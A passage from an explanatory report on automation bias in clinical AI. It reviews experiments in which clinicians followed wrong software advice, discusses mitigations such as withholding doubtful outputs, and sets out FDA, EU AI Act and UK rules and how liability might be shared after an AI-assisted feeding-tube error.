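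The 7% comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and two weeks later with software. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. One such test requires 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 estimates with software, an expert who had been right alone followed the software to the wrong side.

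The two teams counted different things. Suppose a clinician reads 100 images with software that is wrong on 30 of them. Without the software, she would have been right on 24 of those 30. With it, she changes 9 of those 24 right answers to wrong ones. She keeps her wrong answers on the other six images, and three of them happen to match the software's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
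| Errors on images with wrong advice | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Answers that match the wrong advice | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Right answers given up when the advice was wrong | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Right answers given up, as a share of all images | 9 of 100 | 9% |

The 80% figure comes from the first measure and the 7% figure from the last. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors reading breast images, used the second measure, which also counts people who would have made the same error unaided.

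The mammography losses are smaller as a share of all images. If the radiologists would have been right about 80% of the time without the wrong suggestions, the least experienced lost 60 points on 12 of 40 images, or 18% of all images. The most experienced lost 37 points, or 11%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the correct suggestions must have helped radiologists reach 80%. The pathology figure is larger if one counts only the estimates where a harmful switch was possible. Rosbach and colleagues don't report how many there were, but if the software was on the wrong side of 25% for a quarter of the estimates and the experts had been right alone on 80% of those, they gave up about a third of those right answers.

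The studies' designs also contributed to the difference in their results. The radiologists learned to trust the software from ten correct suggestions in a row, just before it gave a wrong one. They also had to choose the exact BI-RADS category, and because categories 1 and 2 both mean benign, some of their errors might have made no difference to a patient. The pathologists used a working program that made its own mistakes, and their answers only had to fall on the correct side of a cutoff.

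Neither percentage predicts results in a screening programme, where suggestions are presumably wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 participants in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.0 without it.

### How far experience protects

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). This group included only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

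A smaller experiment found a sharper contrast between inexperienced and very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. On scans where the software marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. However, each group apparently had three readers, so one unusual person could have changed the result. The very experienced readers could also have changed their answers on some scans in both directions, leaving the total the same.

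Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved towards the software's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). The average was 0.51, and it fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), although only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest group. The scale counts moves towards good and bad advice the same. An expert who relies less on the software will therefore reject more of its errors but also more of its valid corrections, and Rosbach and colleagues warn about the lost corrections too.

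Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the software slightly less, but those who were more confident after seeing its output had relied on it more. A clinician's confidence after seeing the output is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a similar finding. When trainee radiologists changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing the software's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the software more than their first judgment.

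Experienced clinicians may also lose skill if software does much of the looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the effect is real, hospitals can't count on today's experienced doctors to keep catching errors at the same rate.

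### Time pressure and the effort of checking

For half of the images, the pathologists had to answer before a ten-second countdown ended. To measure its effect, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's own earlier estimate and the software's:

*final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × software's estimate*

The software's estimate therefore influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. An expert who first put the tumour cells at 20% and then saw 40% on the screen would end up near 29% (leaving out the model's constant term), which is about halfway to the software's figure and above the 25% line.

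Under the countdown, the software's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Those estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but the 19 estimates on each side varied widely, so chance could easily produce the difference.

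The software reduced the experts' average error from about 14 points to 12, but it led to 38 harmful switches across the 25% line and only 29 helpful ones. This can happen because even a large correction doesn't change the decision unless it crosses the line, and a small shift near the line can reverse it. A hospital that judged dosing software by its average error could miss the same problem near the dose at which a drug becomes toxic.

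Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown poorly simulates a busy ward. Ward staff under pressure can skip the check altogether, and are more likely to if it is laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

Making the check easy doesn't ensure that clinicians do it properly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. The median reader detected 39% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 71% otherwise. The image was already open, but readers fixed their gaze on these cases less and for a shorter time. The students in the prescribing experiment may also have looked without taking in what they saw.

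### Training and reminders

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians who used ChatGPT. All 44 participants practised in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

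*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

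These averages appear to cover all six patients. If the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Physicians were still misled after taking the course. Whether it helped them is unknown, because everyone in the trial had taken it. A control group without the course might have lost 14 points or 30. Any course on automation bias also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that teaching doctors to avoid bias has had inconsistent results. A doctor who has never learned that methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly won't recognise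 a daily dose as an error, even if she is sceptical of computers.

A later trial added a warning at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians evaluated six patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The group that saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the group that did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

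This is the best result for any measure here that leaves the software's advice on the screen. The same physicians got both cues, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. Using planted errors may also overstate how well the traffic light works. Other models can probably spot an error that a person has inserted into a sound answer, but they may make the same errors that a model makes by itself, and then the light would be green. At Penda Health, about a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error.

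### Explanations

After his mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that it might help to display the software's confidence and to teach users how it reaches its results. The experiment had tested neither. The melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues included both, but there was little sign that either made clinicians more accurate.

Evidence from other fields is no clearer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results for nearly every kind of explanation. In some experiments, users shown the evidence against a recommendation spent longer considering the recommendation, while in others the evidence only added mental effort. Describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect elsewhere. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*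 adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much work an explanation saves. The pathology software marked the cells it had detected, but an expert would have had to redo most of the counting to check whether it had classified hundreds of them correctly. The experts still moved towards its estimates when their own were better. By contrast, a doctor can compare a line drawn along a feeding tube with the X-ray in seconds. But this comparison would catch only some errors. At Kangwon, the software traced the coiled tube largely correctly but called it safe, so a doctor who checked only whether the line matched the tube would have found nothing wrong.

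### Withholding doubtful outputs

Selective prediction is the most direct remedy because it withholds advice that is likely to be wrong, so clinicians can't follow it. Developers have usually estimated its benefit by assuming that clinicians who get no advice do as well as they would without any software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They cite their 2023 randomised study, which also used written cases of hospital patients, as an example of wrong predictions leading to wrong diagnoses.

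The 259 clinicians in the newer experiment treated patients with acute respiratory failure, who cannot breathe well enough to supply the body with oxygen. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment. The software scored each cause from 0 to 100.

Every clinician first treated three patients without software and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one score was potentially harmful. One group saw all the scores. For the other, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the software's score was wrong or would have been withheld.

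| | No software | All scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians lost 12 points when they saw the wrong scores, and withholding the scores restored 5 of them. The main analysis compared each version only with clinicians working alone, so it doesn't establish that the 5-point difference is more than chance. The types of error changed more clearly. Clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments but still left out needed ones as often as when they saw wrong scores. In pneumonia, leaving out a needed treatment may be the worse error, because an untreated patient can deteriorate quickly.

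Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the software had found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making everyone confirm that the software "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the other conditions. For example, a doctor who sees that heart failure is likely gives a drug to remove fluid and may think less about pneumonia if its score is missing.

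Familiarity with decision support may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the share of needed treatments they left out rose by 2 percentage points under withholding, compared with 13 points among those who had not. The groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the experiment was too small to support firm conclusions about them.

The software in this experiment decided which scores to withhold by using the patients' known diagnoses, which a hospital would not have. It therefore withheld every wrong score, and the researchers made it less perfect by having it withhold some correct ones too (about 11% of those withheld). Real software has to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold more correct ones. Clinicians would respond to the missing scores in the same way.

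### Answering before seeing the output

Clinicians who write down their own answer before seeing the software's can compare the two and see any disagreement. The record also lets a reviewer tell later whether a clinician changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's, or was wrong from the start.

Answering first does not stop clinicians from moving toward the software's answer. The pathologists had all made their own estimates first and still moved about halfway, although few would have remembered them after two weeks. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) left no such gap. Its 50 physicians watched a video of a woman or man with chest pain, answered questions about the patient's care and then reconsidered after advice from GPT-4. This design records every change of mind, but to learn whether answering first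 protects anyone, researchers have to compare these physicians with others who see the advice from the start.

A change of mind can also be a good sign. When the trainee radiologists changed their BI-RADS ratings, they gave two main reasons about equally often: the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. An overlooked finding is a reason to look at the image again, but switching out of greater trust in the software is worrying. Software could ask clinicians for their reason whenever they switch, which would take a few seconds.

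The larger drawback is that the software saves no time if a doctor has to work through every case in full before seeing the output, as staff at the London hospital pointed out about feeding tubes. It can only improve accuracy, and someone has to decide whether that improvement justifies the price of the software and the time spent on disagreements.

Answering before seeing the machine's output also does not help with false confirmation, where the output matches the clinician's own wrong answer. It may even make the error harder to correct, because the clinician has already committed to that answer in writing.

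### Checks for the dose, the tube and the patch

None of the experiments in this section involved drug doses, feeding tubes or psoriasis, so applying their results to these tasks is an inference. The table lists what each check would use and what its drawbacks would be.

| | Drug order | Feeding tube | Red, scaly patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Drug reference; recalculation from current weight and kidney results | The tube's whole path on the X-ray | Other areas of skin; response to treatment; biopsy |
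| Main cost | About a minute per drug | Usually under a minute of a skilled reader's time | Weeks of waiting, or a scar |
| What to record first | Intended dose, route and interval | Answers to the four criteria | Other possible diagnoses and a review date |
| Likely error if software withholds its answer | Leaving out a needed drug | Delaying a feed | Putting off a biopsy |

Looking up a drug order is quick, but there are many orders. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, 934 raised no alert and 4 of those were dangerous. Looking up all 934 at a minute each would take more than 15 hours, or nearly 4 hours for each dangerous order. Suppose that 2 of the 4 were among 50 orders for drugs with little margin for error, such as methotrexate, anticoagulants and anything a doctor doses by a child's weight. Checking those 50 would take 50 minutes and could catch both. Prescribers would still miss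 the other two, but they might keep doing a check this short.

The doctor who signed for daily methotrexate noticed that the software's dose conflicted with the one she intended, but she explained the conflict away, so recording her intended dose would not have been enough. She needed a rule requiring prescribers to check a drug reference before signing when there is such a conflict over a high-risk drug. The rule would have added a minute to this order and no time to orders where the software's dose matched hers.

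For feeding-tube checks, the order in which the doctor sees the X-ray and the software's label matters most. The eye-tracking result suggests that a doctor who first reads "tube in stomach" will look at the X-ray less carefully. The software could hide its label until the doctor has traced the tube and recorded whether it meets each of the four criteria. Where a hospital already requires those answers on a form, this adds almost no work.

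The hospital could then allow feeding only if both the doctor and the software judge the tube safe. Suppose doctors wrongly approve 4% of tubes in the lung, as the Glasgow doctors did, and software approves one unsafe tube in seven, as at Kangwon. Of 1,000 tubes in the lung, the doctors alone would approve 40 and the software alone about 143. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 6 of these tubes. At worst, the software would approve all 40 that the doctors missed, and the rule would let through as many as the doctors alone. The software would also delay feeding through about 4% of correctly placed tubes until someone checked them again.

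That protection lasts only as long as doctors keep reading as carefully as they did before. If they come to rely on the software to catch their mistakes and begin to approve 10% of the tubes that are in the lung, the doctors and software together could approve up to 100. A hospital could check for this by comparing the answers doctors recorded before they saw the label with the final radiology reports.

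The practitioner and the app were both wrong about the patch on the shin, so comparing their answers or requiring them to agree would not have helped. He needed evidence that did not depend on how the patch looked. A biopsy provides it, but few practitioners would biopsy every scaly patch. A slower test is to treat the patch and see whether it clears. Suppose 10 of 100 single patches are cancers, and within six weeks of treatment 70 of the 90 inflamed patches clear and one cancer seems to improve. Biopsying only the patches that did not improve would find 9 of the 10 cancers with 29 biopsies instead of 100.

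The nine patients would have waited six weeks for a diagnosis, which usually does little harm in Bowen's disease. If a patch has already failed to respond to one treatment, the patient has already had that wait, and the patch should be biopsied now. The tenth patient's diagnosis depends on a second review, because a steroid cream can mask a cancer for a time.

Practitioners should set the review date before opening the app, so that a reassuring label doesn't stop them from setting one. The respiratory-failure experiment suggests that if the app withholds an answer, they may take that as a reason to do nothing. A message such as "Cannot assess this patch. Arrange a biopsy or referral if it persists" would at least give them a next step, though researchers would have to test whether practitioners follow it.

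## Who must check the output and who answers for the error

Regulators act mainly before a hospital buys the software. They decide whether anyone outside the company must examine it first, and how much the company may rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. Courts usually decide separately who must compensate an injured patient, under general rules on negligence and defective products.

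### When US rules rely on the clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a term that covers much clinical software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

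1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal such as a heart tracing, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

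The table shows how FDA classifies some of its own examples.

| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a prescriber about a drug interaction or an allergy | No, if the prescriber can review the basis | Compares the patient's record with reference information |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug | No, on the same condition | Compares a laboratory result with set limits |
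| Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote | Yes | Gives a specific answer for an urgent decision |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | Yes | Advises the patient, not a clinician |
| Identifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant from an image | Yes | Analyses a medical image |

An X-ray program that labels a feeding tube "safe" is also a device, even if it traces the tube clearly enough for any trained doctor to check. Skin photographs count as medical images too, even those taken for another reason. One justification for treating images differently is that a doctor can look at the X-ray but can't see how a neural network weighed its pixels, whereas a rule about two drugs can be stated in one sentence.

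A single product can have both device and non-device functions. Software that ranks diagnoses from a practitioner's typed description of a scaly patch might not be a device, but a function that analyses an uploaded photograph of the patch is a device. A language model given the typed description could still fail the fourth criterion, because FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies.

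Dosing software is harder to classify. FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, but it treats a series of troponin tests (blood tests for heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern. When software fits a dose to several vancomycin levels, those levels could arguably count as either.

A program that gives one specific treatment instruction normally fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. A program that proposes weekly methotrexate for arthritis might qualify by the same reasoning. If a fault then made it propose a daily dose, the prescriber and pharmacist would have to catch an error in software that FDA had never reviewed.

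According to the National Law Review, the January revision also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, along with how automated the software is. FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information.

Time is only part of the problem. The students in the prescribing experiment had no time limit, yet they rarely looked up the dangerous drugs that the software missed. The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, but they may not do so. When an alert fails to appear, they have no recommendation to review. FDA recommends that software report missing or unexpected input, which could reveal that a patient's weight is missing but not that the program's rules omit a drug interaction.

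### What Europe requires of the manufacturer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The company must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Making doctors aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since physicians who had completed a course on evaluating AI output still followed planted errors. A manufacturer of software that checks feeding tubes could print a warning about the bias on every screen without changing how often doctors accept a false "safe" result. But Article 14 also requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, so a regulator could argue that a warning is not enough if doctors routinely miss the software's errors. The one specific check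 that Article 14 sets out, separate confirmation by two competent people, applies to remote biometric identification and not to medicine.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for reducing this bias as asymmetrically divided. Article 14 mainly addresses the company that provides the system, but the hospital decides how many wards a doctor covers at night and whether nurses can open an X-ray. Those conditions may matter more than anything the system displays.

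AI medical software is high-risk under the EU AI Act if the EU's device rules require an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. Under the current device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, which requires a notified body. Feeding-tube and skin-lesion classifiers would therefore be covered, as would dosing software that uses machine learning. A prescribing program that only applies rules written by people probably isn't AI under the Act, so Article 14 would not apply to the most common drug alerts.

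None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

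The rules may change again before they apply. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry wanted a single set of requirements within the device rules, and the European Commission has proposed something similar. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the proposal unless lawmakers copy the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, into the device rules. Otherwise, removing a duplicate obligation for manufacturers could also remove a safeguard for patients that exists nowhere else.

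On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlapping requirements but wanted healthcare institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee approved this position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament and member states' governments still have to agree on a text.

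AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* describes a less noticed part of the reform, a proposal to move software that informs care in non-serious situations into Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Such software would probably also be exempt from Article 14, because the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only when a notified body is involved. Software that checks feeding tubes would probably stay in a higher class, since a misplaced tube can kill. A skin app's class could depend on whether its maker describes it as a tool for rashes or for cancer, although the same red patch could be either.

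### The UK's plans

In September 2026, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published the recommendations of a commission chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but it still has to turn many of them into legislation and guidance.

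techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* says the commission wants the rules to make clear when certain low-risk decision support is not a medical device. Simple drug alerts might benefit. The commission also recommends staged authorisations, which would let hospitals use promising software under controlled conditions while evidence builds up.

Staged authorisation would suit tube-checking software, because developers have tested it on few misplaced tubes. A few hospitals could use it, with doctors still reading every X-ray, until the regulator had results from enough misplaced tubes to judge it.

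The same approach could apply to skin software that discharges patients without a clinician reviewing each case. Such software can't mislead a clinician, but no clinician is there to question a false "benign" result. Clinicians could review every case at first and later only a sample. The sample would have to include many lesions that the software labelled benign, because reviewing only its warnings would never reveal a missed cancer.

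The commission's earlier call for evidence received 761 responses. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group considered current liability law insufficient or saw significant gaps in it, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Many clinicians also didn't know that they could report faults in AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. If nobody reports it, a fault that affects one tube in 200 may look like an unrelated human error at each hospital.

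### A tube in the left lung

An invented case makes the arguments about responsibility easier to judge. A junior doctor is covering four wards at night. A sedated patient's bedside X-ray is pale, and part of the feeding tube is hard to follow. The software has labelled the tube "safe". The doctor opens the image, where the tip appears to be below the diaphragm, and lets the feed start. The tube is in the left lung, and the patient develops severe pneumonia and survives with permanent damage.

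The hospital bought the software to shorten the wait for feeding and has no radiologist on duty at night. The manufacturer advertised an accuracy of 96% without mentioning that its test included only seven misplaced tubes, one of which the software passed as correctly placed. The manufacturer's instructions require a doctor to check every image.

### The doctor made the decision

One view is that the doctor answers for the injury because the doctor started the feed. On this view, people answer for decisions they were free to make differently, and this doctor was free to reject the label. The software can't answer in the doctor's place because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Holding the doctor responsible also gives doctors a strong reason to look at the image.

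But a doctor who is free to reject the software's label may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. If no competent doctor could have seen the error, being free to overrule the software did not help prevent it.

In this case, the doctor could not follow the tube's whole path, so the image did not meet the UK's four criteria. This warning did not depend on the software, and a careful doctor would have asked for another X-ray or a second opinion regardless of the label. The doctor therefore bears some responsibility, though less than one who never opened the image would.

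### The doctor could not realistically check

Others say that holding clinicians responsible makes them a "liability sink", meaning they take the blame for failures that began elsewhere. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the commission's recognition of this risk. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, she agrees with the commission that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage.

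The argument excuses the doctor in this case only if two more premises are true. One is that a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct labels and has four wards to cover can't stay as watchful as someone reading X-rays without software. The other is that the manufacturer and hospital could have foreseen this. If both are true, the accident resulted from a badly designed system, and the doctor's error was the last failure in it.

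A general tendency to become less watchful doesn't show that a particular doctor was unable to check. If courts accepted this tendency as a complete excuse, doctors would have less reason to try.

An experiment could help separate the two. Suppose 10 of 100 comparable doctors allow this feed when they read the X-ray without software, and 40 of another 100 allow it after the software labels it "safe". The label then accounts for about 30 of the 40 errors, which is strong evidence of a design problem. But 60 doctors still refused, so the check was possible. If 95 had allowed the feed, blaming this doctor would make little sense.

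### Sharing the responsibility

Medical Protection argues that responsibility should rest with those best able to control or reduce the risk. In the invented case, three parties each controlled part of it. The manufacturer chose how many misplaced tubes to test and what to tell buyers. The hospital set the doctor's workload and could have tried the software on its own old X-rays before buying it. The doctor controlled only the final decision. By that argument, all three should share responsibility.

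The commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers clearly assign these responsibilities, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A contract could state who monitors the software's errors, who pays to retrain it and who must tell doctors about a newly discovered fault.

When several parties share responsibility for an error, they can easily all avoid it. The manufacturer would cite its instructions, the hospital would blame the doctor and the doctor would blame the label, while an injured patient would have to gather evidence against all three. The patient also has no say in the contract, and a large company could write it so that a small hospital carried most of the risk.

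These problems are serious but not decisive. If the patient could claim the full sum from the hospital, the hospital could recover shares from the others. It is also far better placed than the patient to demand the manufacturer's test results. The instructions should count for little if the company sold the software as a way to save doctors time, because fully checking every image would use up much of the time saved.

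### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme would pay the patient without deciding who was to blame. The patient's needs are the same whether the doctor was careless or the software was badly tested, and proving fault against several parties can take years. Those who benefit from the software can spread the cost. If this is right, a patient should only have to prove that the misplaced feed caused the injury to be compensated. New Zealand already compensates treatment injuries without proof of fault.

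A scheme might leave nobody with a financial reason to prevent the next accident, but it could address this by charging more for software with a worse record. If one tube in 2,500 led to a payment of £100,000, a levy of £40 per tube would cover the payments. A manufacturer whose software caused half as many injuries would pay £20 per tube.

A fund reserved for injuries involving AI is harder to justify, because a patient whose doctor misread the same X-ray without software would have the same damaged lungs but would still have to prove negligence. The fairest solution is to cover every injury from a misplaced feeding tube. This would cost more and need public money or contributions from all hospitals, but it would avoid disputes about whether the software's label had influenced the doctor.

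Patients would still have to prove what caused the injury. That is straightforward here, because feed went directly into a lung, but sedated patients often get pneumonia for other reasons. Investigators would also need to find out why the label was wrong and why the doctor accepted it, because the same software could be checking another patient's tube the next night.
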